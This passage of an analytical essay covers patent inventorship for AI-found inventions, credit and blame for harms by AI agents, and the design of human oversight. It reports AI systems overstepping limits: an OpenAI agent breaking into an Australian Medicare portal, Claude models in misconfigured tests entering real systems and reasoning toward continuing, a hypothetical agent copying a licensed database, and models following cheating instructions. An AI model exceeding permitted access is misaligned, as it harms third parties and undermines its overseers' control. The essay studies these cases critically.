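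However, this argument does not support the standard in every case the standard covers. When contributions are hard to separate, that difficulty is a reason to adopt some default. But the agent clearly supplied the structure of the drug company's molecule, so the difficulty gives no reason to call the organiser an inventor. Mukherjee and Chang need a different argument for cases where the idea is known to have come from the machine, such as the value of bringing an invention to the public.

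Their standard would also credit work that courts have long distinguished from inventing. The laboratory staff who make and test the molecule might qualify by following an ordinary procedure, and the head of research by organising the project. Filing a full patent application counts as reduction to practice, so an agent that drafts the application could do most of that part too.

Mukherjee and Chang cite section 9(3) as a sign that rules of this kind are workable. The British experience is weak evidence for that, because courts have hardly applied the rule and few people seem to rely on it. They acknowledge the objection that such a standard might lower the value people place on human creativity, but reply that the rights would go to humans and that the law must put a workable rule first. Giving the rights to humans answers the worry about rewarding machines, but the person who organised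 the work would still receive credit for an idea that was not theirs.

### Letting owners file without an inventor

In August 2026 two lawyers at the patent firm Sterne Kessler proposed removing the inventor's name. They argue that AI systems are already inventing molecules, and that the US patent office obscures this by treating these systems as laboratory tools, which the lawyers call a legal fiction.

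One of their examples is an antibiotic called DN1. An AI system generated nearly 30 million candidate structures, and the researchers made and tested 22 of them, including DN1, which proved potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. The researchers had defined the problem and set the criteria for a good candidate, but they did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. The lawyers say they lack the facts to judge who legally invented DN1, but the researchers' position resembles that of the specifier.

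Like Crowell, the lawyers fear that courts will find errors of inventorship in such patents that nobody can correct. They would solve this with three changes to the Patent Act:

- The definition of an inventor would refer to an "inventive entity" instead of an individual.
- The legal or equitable owner of an invention could apply for the patent, without having received the rights from a human inventor.
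- Inventors would no longer have to sign an oath or declaration.

Applicants would still have to publish how to make and use the invention, but a patent would no longer fail just because nobody could identify the person who conceived the invention. The lawyers see no constitutional obstacle, since *Thaler v. Vidal* rested on the wording of the statute. That is open to argument, because James Madison, defending the constitutional clause on patents, wrote of the claims of "individuals".

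They also considered a smaller reform that would stop courts from invalidating a claim because an AI had conceived it. They rejected this because it might tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their contribution. This is a good reason to prefer owner filing to a rule that still names an inventor but forbids anyone to question the choice.

The main gap in the proposal is that it allows the owner to file without establishing who the owner is. A company now gets its title by assignment from a human inventor. If the agent invented the molecule, the law needs another basis for ownership. The drug company will point out that it ran the agent, the developer may cite its licence terms, and the supplier may argue that its copied database made the discovery possible. Contracts could settle much of this between the company and the developer, but they would not bind the supplier to terms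 it never agreed to.

Owner filing could also hurt human inventors. U.S. Surgical found Choi because the trocar patent had left him out, and the court then examined who had conceived what. If patents named no inventors, a company could take a contractor's idea and present it as the work of its AI agent. The contractor could still claim ownership but would have to prove conception, the inquiry the proposal was meant to avoid. The proposal also drops the declaration for every invention, including those made without AI. A rule limited to inventions for which the applicant discloses an AI's role would do less damage.

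### Splitting up the idea of an inventor

In *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz criticises both sides of the DABUS dispute. He opposes both making AI systems inventors and keeping a "hollowed-out requirement for human intellectual labour". In his view, courts still insist that a natural person created the invention, although human contributions to AI-assisted discovery are increasingly nominal. His main example is the Swiss ruling on DABUS.

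Queloz's paper *The Invented Inventor* traces the concept of the inventor from the guilds of Venice through the Romantic idea of genius to corporate research. The concept came to serve four purposes: giving people an incentive to innovate, spreading knowledge, justifying a monopoly, and deciding who came first. He thinks that one concept can no longer serve all four purposes and that each should have its own.

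Splitting the concept of inventorship is less radical than it sounds, because US law has already separated priority from conception. In the CRISPR dispute, the date of conception could decide who got the patent, but applications filed under the present law compete mainly on their filing dates. Publication also depends on what the application contains, not on whose name is on it.

Justifying the monopoly is harder. An old reason for letting Pannu stop others from making his lens is that he thought of it. The company can't give that reason for a molecule that only the agent thought of, so it would have to rely on what it spent or what the public gains. Those reasons may support a shorter or narrower right, or no right at all if finding the next molecule costs a few hundred dollars and needs no testing.

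Queloz's claim that human contributions are increasingly nominal is true of only some cases. Thaler's case is poor evidence of a general trend, since he had spent years trying to show that it involved no human inventor. The specifier supplied the chemical core, and the two engineers in the patent office's transaxle example redesigned the casing and added a clip. A law written for single-sentence prompts might deprive people like them of a useful test. But a contribution can be substantial and still fall short of a complete conception, and the present US standard does not handle such contributions well.

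### What each rule gains and loses

The incentive argument is much stronger for drugs than for pictures, because a picture is finished when the generator delivers it, while a promising molecule still has to go through trials. The Sterne Kessler lawyers point out that bringing a drug to market often costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Investors want protection for that money, and their case, like the record producer's, does not depend on there being a human inventor.

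For the same reason, certainty matters most to companies that must spend heavily after the discovery. An unchecked test serves them badly because they get the patent quickly, spend years on trials, and may then learn from a competitor's lawyers that no human conceived the molecule. Owner filing would remove that risk if Congress settled who owns an agent's invention. Functional equivalence would reduce the risk, but lawyers would soon argue over who had organised or verified enough.

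Both proposals would encourage companies to publish their results instead of keeping them secret. This benefit is smaller for drugs than it may appear, because regulators require a good deal of disclosure before approving one. The larger benefit would be more honesty about how discoveries are made. Under the present US standard, a company that accurately describes its agent's work may be providing evidence that invalidates its patent, so it has a strong incentive to describe a prompt as the conception of the invention.

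Naming an inventor without testing the contribution also distorts credit. Colleagues, employers and prize committees reasonably take a patent as evidence that the named people had the idea. If companies routinely name whoever was available, a chemist who did design a molecule can no longer use a patent to prove it.

If a legislature wants companies to have patents on molecules that their agents found, it is better to grant the right openly to an owner or organiser than to keep a conception requirement that nobody checks. The unchecked requirement gives a similar result in most cases but leads to false declarations. People who contributed could still receive credit in a separate statement of what each did, much as Khanna, Putterman and Song described their own part in the spanning-tree algorithm. The case for openly granting the right to an owner or organiser is weaker for copyright in text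 and pictures, because there is little investment left to protect.

### The named person as inventor

The named person signed the inventor's declaration but took no part in finding the molecule. The US patent office would probably accept his name, and he would remain the listed inventor as long as nobody sued. A competitor's lawyer could show that he wasn't the inventor by asking him under oath when he first thought of the structure. The company could not save the patent by naming the goal-giver or the specifier instead, because neither had conceived the molecule.

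He would also fail the test in Germany, because his signature had no influence on the success. The company would do better to name the specifier, whose chemical core shaped the solution, and perhaps the selector. But the German patent office would not normally check who the inventor was, and the error would matter only if one of his colleagues or someone at the developer claimed the invention.

He would not qualify even under the more generous rules. Under section 9(3), credit goes to whoever made the arrangements, and he made none. Mukherjee and Chang would look for someone who had organised the search, verified the molecule and reduced it to practice. Under the Sterne Kessler proposal, the company would not have to find an inventor and would no longer need his signature.

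## From credit to blame: does the same test work for harm?

The head of research did not invent the molecule, because she never had its structure in mind. She can offer a similar defence when the supplier asks who copied its database of compounds. She asked for a drug, the agent decided to copy the database, and the possibility never occurred to her. If she gets no credit for the molecule because she didn't conceive of it, it seems only fair to excuse her from blame for the copying for the same reason.

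### The symmetry thesis

Her defence relies on what can be called the symmetry thesis:

1. A person deserves credit for a result only if they had the idea of it, or of a significant part of it.
2. Credit and blame depend on the same thing, which is being the source of the result.
3. So a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had the idea of the harm, or of a significant part of it.
4. Someone who gives an agent only a goal has no idea of the means it will choose.
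5. So that person deserves neither credit for a good result nor blame for harm the agent does along the way.

The first premise is roughly right for inventions and proofs. People can earn credit for checking or explaining a proof, but this differs from credit for finding it. The fourth premise is often true, but a manager who tells an agent to win a contract "whatever it takes" may have a fair idea of what it will do and prefer not to be told.

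The second premise is the doubtful one. In *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, Cohen Ganot (2025) argues for something close to it, treating control as the common basis of authorship and liability. She concludes that those who benefit from exclusive rights in a scientific paper should generally be liable for misconduct in it. Medical journals' standard criteria already require an author to be accountable for every aspect of the work, as Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues pointed out in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023).

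But these rules only require whoever takes the credit to answer for the errors. The symmetry thesis also requires that whoever gets no credit has nothing to answer for, which the rules don't imply. A law requiring licensed drivers to carry insurance does not excuse an unlicensed driver who causes a crash.

One case counts against the second premise. A technician leaves a laboratory window open overnight, and a mould spore drifts onto a dish. If the mould turns out to kill bacteria, he gets no credit for the antibiotic, but if it ruins a patient's only tissue sample, he is to blame. He did the same thing in either case and foresaw neither outcome.

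Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this difference a credit-blame asymmetry. On traditional theories, people deserve blame for an outcome they did not intend if they were reckless or negligent, but they earn credit only through effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text without reading it can therefore deserve blame for its errors but hardly any praise for its merits.

The asymmetry likely exists because people owe one another care but not inventions. The technician had a duty to protect the sample but not to discover an antibiotic, and a person can fail in a duty without any talent or plan.

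Credit and blame are still symmetric in a more limited way. People deserve credit for foreseeing a danger and guarding against it, and blame for ignoring it. But the head of research cannot show that she is blameless just by saying she never thought of the danger. She also has to explain why she had no reason to think of it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the control condition, which they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of making decisions responds to reasons. They do not need to have been able to do otherwise. Suppose a learner turns right in a car with dual controls,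 and the instructor would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go left. The learner still steered the car herself, so she is responsible for the turn.

Fischer and Ravizza extend the account to consequences. The process that leads from the action to its result must also be sensitive to what the person does. With an AI agent, the test is whether different instructions would have changed its behaviour. If one sentence about the supplier's licence would have prevented the copying, what happened to the database depended on how the head of research worded her instructions. If the agent would have copied it anyway, she controlled only whether to start the agent and what it could reach.

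Earlier control can be enough for blame. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Likewise, someone asleep while an agent runs cannot correct it, but may be responsible for having started it without limits.

Knowledge causes more difficulty than control, since almost everyone who types a prompt does so freely. The head of research did not know that the agent would copy the database. But carelessness depends on less specific knowledge, and she may have known that there was a serious risk, or known facts that would have alerted a careful person to it.

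### The responsibility gap and the achievement gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias first argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. The maker of an ordinary machine can know how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual can rely on that. A machine that learns may act on rules that its maker never wrote and its operator cannot predict, so perhaps neither has enough control or knowledge to be blameworthy.

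Mukherjee and Chang have a related worry about legal liability for agents. They expect accountability to become diffuse as control shifts back and forth between user and machine. This is less of a problem for blame than for inventorship, because two people can each be fully at fault for the same fire, one for failing to put away a solvent and the other for switching off the alarm. Deciding whether a person took reasonable care does not require separating their contribution from the machine's.

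Matthias was right that nobody can predict an agent's individual steps, but people can often foresee a kind of harm without knowing its details. The owner of an aggressive dog can expect it to bite a visitor without knowing which one. Foresight also improves with experience, so although the first agent to exceed its permissions may surprise everyone, later users have less excuse. The responsibility gap is therefore real, but it covers only harms of a kind that a careful person had no reason to expect.

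In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons or making them put things right. If one of these makes no sense after a machine does harm, another may still be appropriate. His argument is persuasive about what people can do after an accident. A company whose agent does something nobody could have expected can still explain what happened and repair the damage, and the law may make it pay even if it wasn't at fault. But none of this shows that anyone deserves censure, which is what Matthias doubted.

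John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) described the achievement gap, a counterpart for good results. As machines take over the skilled parts of a job, people put less effort and ability into the results, so fewer of the results are their achievements. In the credit-blame paper, which they co-wrote with Porsdam Mann, Danaher and Nyholm predict that people who use AI at work may remain blameworthy for what goes wrong while losing credit for what goes right.

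### Where patent ideas carry over

Conception resembles intent. If the specifier had told the agent to copy the whole database, the plan would have been hers, and it would not matter that the agent wrote the code. One difference is that an inventor can claim an invention that other people built, but an idea alone never justifies blame for a harm. For example, a novelist who works out a perfect poisoning has hurt nobody.

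The requirement of a significant contribution resembles the law on helping someone else do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies had let the group use their platforms and had recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group much like any other user and had no close connection to the attack. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model has a similarly weak connection to a particular molecule.

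The Supreme Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which the helper was much closer to the crime. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar for five years and kept records and typed letters for his sales of stolen goods. During one burglary he killed a man. Hamilton was not there and had not planned the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for it because she had knowingly helped an illegal business for years and violence was a foreseeable consequence of burglary. A test modelled on joint inventorship would have cleared her, because she contributed nothing to the idea of the killing.

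Complicity also requires a wrongdoer to assist, and the law does not treat an AI agent as one. A person whose agent does harm unprompted is therefore not its accomplice. Joint inventorship has a similar difficulty when one partner is a machine, but blame does not require a second person, so the specifier can be blamed simply because she was careless.

### A foreseeable risk is enough

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, often because someone missed a risk they should have noticed. A person can be reckless or negligent without planning the harm.

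*Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, shows how little detail a person has to foresee to be liable. Post Office workers left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a break. Two boys went in with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp might get burned.

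Under a conception test, the workers would have been to blame only if they had thought of each step, including the explosion. If negligence worked like that, careless people would escape blame whenever the harm happened in an unusual way. AI agents choose their own means, so the people who use them would almost always escape it.

Foreseeability can also be too easy to satisfy. Harm tends to look more predictable afterwards than it did at the time, and any harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough, since everyone who starts an agent knows that something might go wrong. A fair test must identify a specific risk, such as an agent with a database login taking more than the licence allows, and a precaution a reasonable person would have taken against it, such as a limit on downloads.

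### What a conception test would encourage

People who give an agent instructions can also choose how much to know. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined this experimentally in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first study, 597 participants each reported ten die rolls that only they could see and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

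One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- Participants who had to write an explicit rule for each number on the die were honest about 75% of the time.
- Among participants who chose a set of example reports to train the machine, about 50% were honest.
- Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

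In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

A conception test for blame would treat someone who wrote "report a six whatever the roll" more harshly than someone who turned the dial to profit, because only the first had to spell out the lie. Yet both wanted money they had not earned. The test would reward vagueness by giving companies a reason to set targets for their agents and avoid asking how the agents met them. The start-up that told seven agents to "make as much money as possible" gave them such a target.

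The experiments are weaker evidence about typed prompts. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About 25% said they had asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, which suggests that some instructions looked worse to other people than to those who wrote them. It is also unclear why the dial had such a large effect. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people cheat without feeling dishonest, but participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

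The third study and a similar one on tax evasion also compared human and machine helpers. Humans followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models followed about 60% to 95%. Those models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But if a machine is less likely than a human to refuse a dishonest order, more depends on the person who gives it.

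### How people assign credit and blame

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public assigns credit and blame asymmetrically. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about a fictional blogger, Robin, who either wrote a post by hand, had an ordinary language model write it, or used a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

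The table gives the change in the average rating compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the data for the handwritten version there.

| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
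| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using an ordinary model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries but did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI. Robin also got more blame than credit in every condition, but this is weaker evidence for the asymmetry because it was true even when Robin wrote by hand, and Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable.

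Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so everyone who rated the harmful post was judging a careless person. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would be more lenient towards a user who had checked the post thoroughly and missed an error. It suggests only that people blame someone who is careless with AI about as much as someone who is careless without it, or more.

Participants gave Robin almost as much credit for a post written by the personalised model as for one Robin wrote by hand. They seem to have counted the earlier work that shaped the model. Patent law can similarly credit a person who supplies a building block, but not someone whose past work merely improved the tool.

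### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

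The goal was harmless, and OpenAI called the incident unintentional. If that is right, nobody had the idea of breaking in, so nobody would be to blame under the symmetry thesis.

Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in is debatable. Running an agent without its usual safeguards clearly calls for extra caution, although some safeguards are meant to stop users from requesting harm and may do little to stop an agent that causes harm unasked. OpenAI was also in the best position to prevent the break-in, since it could have restricted what the agent could reach or monitored it during the run. The company's security team had documented the incident by August 12, but only after a review of billions of runs.

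The delay that followed is easier to judge because it did not involve predicting an AI system. The company did not email the Australian agency until September 10. People were in control throughout those four weeks and had the relevant knowledge. They may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but they could have sent an early warning.

Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) shows that some people wanted a criminal case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. The review recommended considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would presumably depend on the precautions a company took, so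 prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone planned the harm.

### The misconfigured tests

In other incidents that year, people had told the models to attack, but only fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into made-up computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Models entered the real systems of three organisations.

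A film crew that fires a real gun, believing it to be loaded with blanks, makes a comparable mistake. Nobody intends to shoot anyone, but the crew should check the gun because the danger is obvious. Connecting a hacking test to the internet is just as obviously dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could each have taken precautions, including checking all routes to the internet beforehand and reading the logs more carefully.

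The number of runs also affects what a person should foresee. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who ran a single test could reasonably consider an incident unlikely, while a company running all of them should expect several. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, in which nobody tells the model to break into anything. But a developer who runs an agent many thousands of times generally has to plan for rarer failures than a person who uses it once.

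Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after discovering a fourth incident, it revised that view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The models' recklessness does not excuse the people who set up the tests, since one purpose of sealing off a test is to contain a model that behaves badly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, but its pre-release testing had not shown that they could be this severe.

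Anthropic also ran experiments that bear on Fischer and Ravizza's condition for consequences, restarting models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they were given. One model attacked much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Another mostly carried on as the signs that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. A better prompt might have been enough for the first model. The second needed a barrier it could not cross, so someone who gave it only a sensible warning would have had less control than they thought.

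These findings come from the company whose conduct is in question. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

### The copied database

Neither the head of research nor the specifier planned the copying, so neither is to blame in the way someone who ordered it would be. Whether either was careless depends on facts that were irrelevant to who invented the molecule.

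Whether the head of research is to blame depends largely on what she knew about the agent's access and the supplier's terms. If she knew that the agent could log in to the database, that the terms allowed the company to look up only single entries, and that agents sometimes exceed their permissions, she had good reason to foresee the copying. She could have asked for a limit on downloads or named someone to set one. Starting the agent without doing either would have been negligent, or reckless if she had actually thought of the risk. If the company's technical staff had assured her that the agent could retrieve only one entry at a time, she would have a good excuse.

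The specifier's chemical core gave her a claim to some credit for the molecule, but it is irrelevant to the copying. Her blame for that depends on what her brief said about how to search. Suppose it told the agent to compare each candidate with every compound in the supplier's database. If she knew the licence terms, she should have realised that the agent could hardly do this without taking far more than the company was allowed to. She would then be more to blame than the head of research, even though she never pictured the copying.

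If the brief instead told the agent to look up single entries and stay within the licence, she took a sensible precaution. That counts in her favour even though the agent ignored the instruction, unless she knew this agent often did so. If she had no reason to think the agent would use the database at all, she deserves no blame for leaving it out of her brief.

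## Supervision: when watching and approving amount to control

The approver was the only person at the drug company who had a chance to stop the copying just before it happened. The agent asked him for permission to export records from the supplier's database, and he clicked to approve. He had formal control over the agent because it needed his consent, but whether he had real control depends on what information the request contained, what he understood and how long he had to think.

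Even a visitor standing next to a stop button can stop a machine, so being able to stop it isn't enough for control. Weapons first led philosophers to ask what else a supervisor needs.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Scholars and policymakers widely agreed that humans should keep such control, but they had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

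They first pointed out that having a human "in the loop" proves little about control. The person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters most, or may only press a button when a light goes on. They then extended Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control by counting the machine as part of how its users make decisions, and from this they derived two necessary conditions for control.

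The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs fails this condition. It did well only because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An agent fails in the same way if it stays within a database licence only because the export function is broken, since it will copy everything as soon as someone repairs the function.

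The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them they have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no one person has both, which leaves a responsibility gap.

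The drug company could easily have such a gap. Its technical staff may know that the agent's login can download the whole database but think the search is the researchers' responsibility. The approver may accept that permissions are his job but believe the login can retrieve only one entry at a time.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system continuously. People can also keep control by choosing carefully where to use it, or by changing its surroundings. For example, self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes. Similarly, the supplier's database could have a limit on downloads.

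The account is therefore better for testing whether a whole organisation has control than whether one supervisor does. A system can be under meaningful human control while the person at the screen controls nothing, because the system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its actions may trace back to an engineer. Such control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control of it, and is to blame for that reason.

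### What the person at the screen needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked at the individual supervisor instead. They took the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and argued that a supervisor can do this only with four things:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
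- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the supervisor can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires being alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who also meets the fourth is effective. So a supervisor who could have stopped an accident and knew how, but didn't bother, is ineffective but still responsible. Lack of knowledge, however, can excuse a supervisor.

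Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation always ignores. An unattractive option does count. Halting a production line for fun is foolish, but someone whose button works can do it. So the delay that refusing would have caused to the search doesn't mean the approver had no choice. He would have had none if the agent would have exported the records whatever he clicked.

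People seem to notice whether overseeing a system gives them a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, and people can feel less responsible than they are.

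Intentions are the hardest of the four to secure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), drawing on workshops about the design of supervisors' jobs, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though such work cannot stop someone who means harm. Sterz and colleagues add that a job may contain conflicting aims. A personnel manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct an AI system's unfair rankings may have to neglect one task to do the other. An approver whose boss wants the search finished by Friday has a similar conflict. Requiring supervisors to write a report whenever they overrule the system is a sensible precaution, but it may lead them to overrule it less often.

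### A supervisor who cannot follow, and one who has no time

Suppose a supervisor can stop an agent at any moment but cannot follow its work because it writes code in a language he doesn't read. He has causal power and self-control but lacks the knowledge to use them well. Unless somebody else understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it, nobody has meaningful control of it.

A supervisor who cannot read the agent's code may still be to blame for being in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who can override the automatic system that steers a plane away from a collision. Pilots should check before the flight, or have someone check for them, that the cockpit will let them do their duty. A pilot who neglects this and then can't avoid a crash may be responsible because of that neglect. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics,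 and if one of those people made the mistake, that person may be responsible instead. In the same way, the supervisor should say that he cannot read the code before he accepts the job. If he does and his manager appoints him anyway, most of the blame moves to the manager.

He also knows that he doesn't understand a particular request, and that can be enough. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the supervision. When refusing is safe, he can reasonably refuse whatever he doesn't understand. This policy fails if he understands almost nothing, because he would have to refuse nearly every request and the agent would be useless.

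A supervisor may understand the agent perfectly but have only a few seconds to decide. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision. This seems to conflict with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on isn't control, but the two cases differ in what the person knows. The factory supervisor sees a worker in danger and knows that the button will help, while the person reacting to the light may know only that it is on.

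A few seconds can therefore be enough if the danger is obvious and one simple action prevents it, but even an expert can't read two hundred lines of code in that time. Very short deadlines can also take away the supervisor's causal power, if the chance to intervene passes before anyone could press a key. In such cases someone has to exercise control earlier, by training the supervisor or restricting what the system can do.

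An agent that asks for permission will normally wait as long as the supervisor likes, so if he had only seconds for each request, the pressure came from his employer, the number of requests or his own impatience.

### Token gestures and the SCHUFA ruling

Lawmakers have known for some time that organisations may appoint supervisors who do no real supervision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. A bank could try to get around this by having an employee sign each refusal without reviewing it.

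The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, meant its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) to prevent token human review. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that the review must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives employees rubber-stamping automatically generated profiles as an example of review that doesn't count.

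The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft guidelines but wanted them to be stronger. The draft contrasted a human who decides on a loan using an automatic profile with an algorithm that decides without any meaningful human input. An employee who has the final say but always follows the profile falls between these two cases.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that if SCHUFA only prepared the decision and a bank employee then made it, neither would have made an automated decision, and the borrower would lose the law's protection. The court saw a risk that companies would get around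 the GDPR this way.

The EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's account that, in practice, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. DataGuidance describes the test as whether lenders give the score a determining role.

The ruling settles which act the GDPR covers, and doesn't assign moral blame to SCHUFA or to anyone at a bank. But the judges considered what actually determined the outcome, as well as who had formal authority to decide. By the same reasoning, a company can't prove human control over an agent just by producing a list of approvals.

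The method needs some care, though, because a reviewer who agrees often may still be checking carefully. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, a conscientious reviewer will agree with it 99 times. To distinguish that reviewer from one who never looks, someone has to see what each does when the system is wrong.

### Responsible charge

Engineers have a stricter rule about signatures. Each US state licenses professional engineers, who put their seal on plans for structures such as buildings and bridges. Licensing rules generally let them seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which means their direct control and personal supervision. Engineers call sealing work they did not direct "plan stamping", and a licensing board can discipline them for it even if the building is safe.

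Under the European guidelines, a thorough review at the end can be enough, whereas an engineer usually has to have been involved while the work was under way. The consequences also differ: a bank that uses a token reviewer loses the benefit of having had a human involved, while an engineer who stamps somebody else's plans risks their own licence.

An engineer could plausibly be in responsible charge of a design that an agent drew up, for example if she set the loads and materials, inspected the calculations at each stage and sent back those she found wrong. Her claim to responsible charge would be much weaker if she first saw the design when it was complete, however good the agent was.

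### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for the design of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The company that provides the system has to make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
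- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

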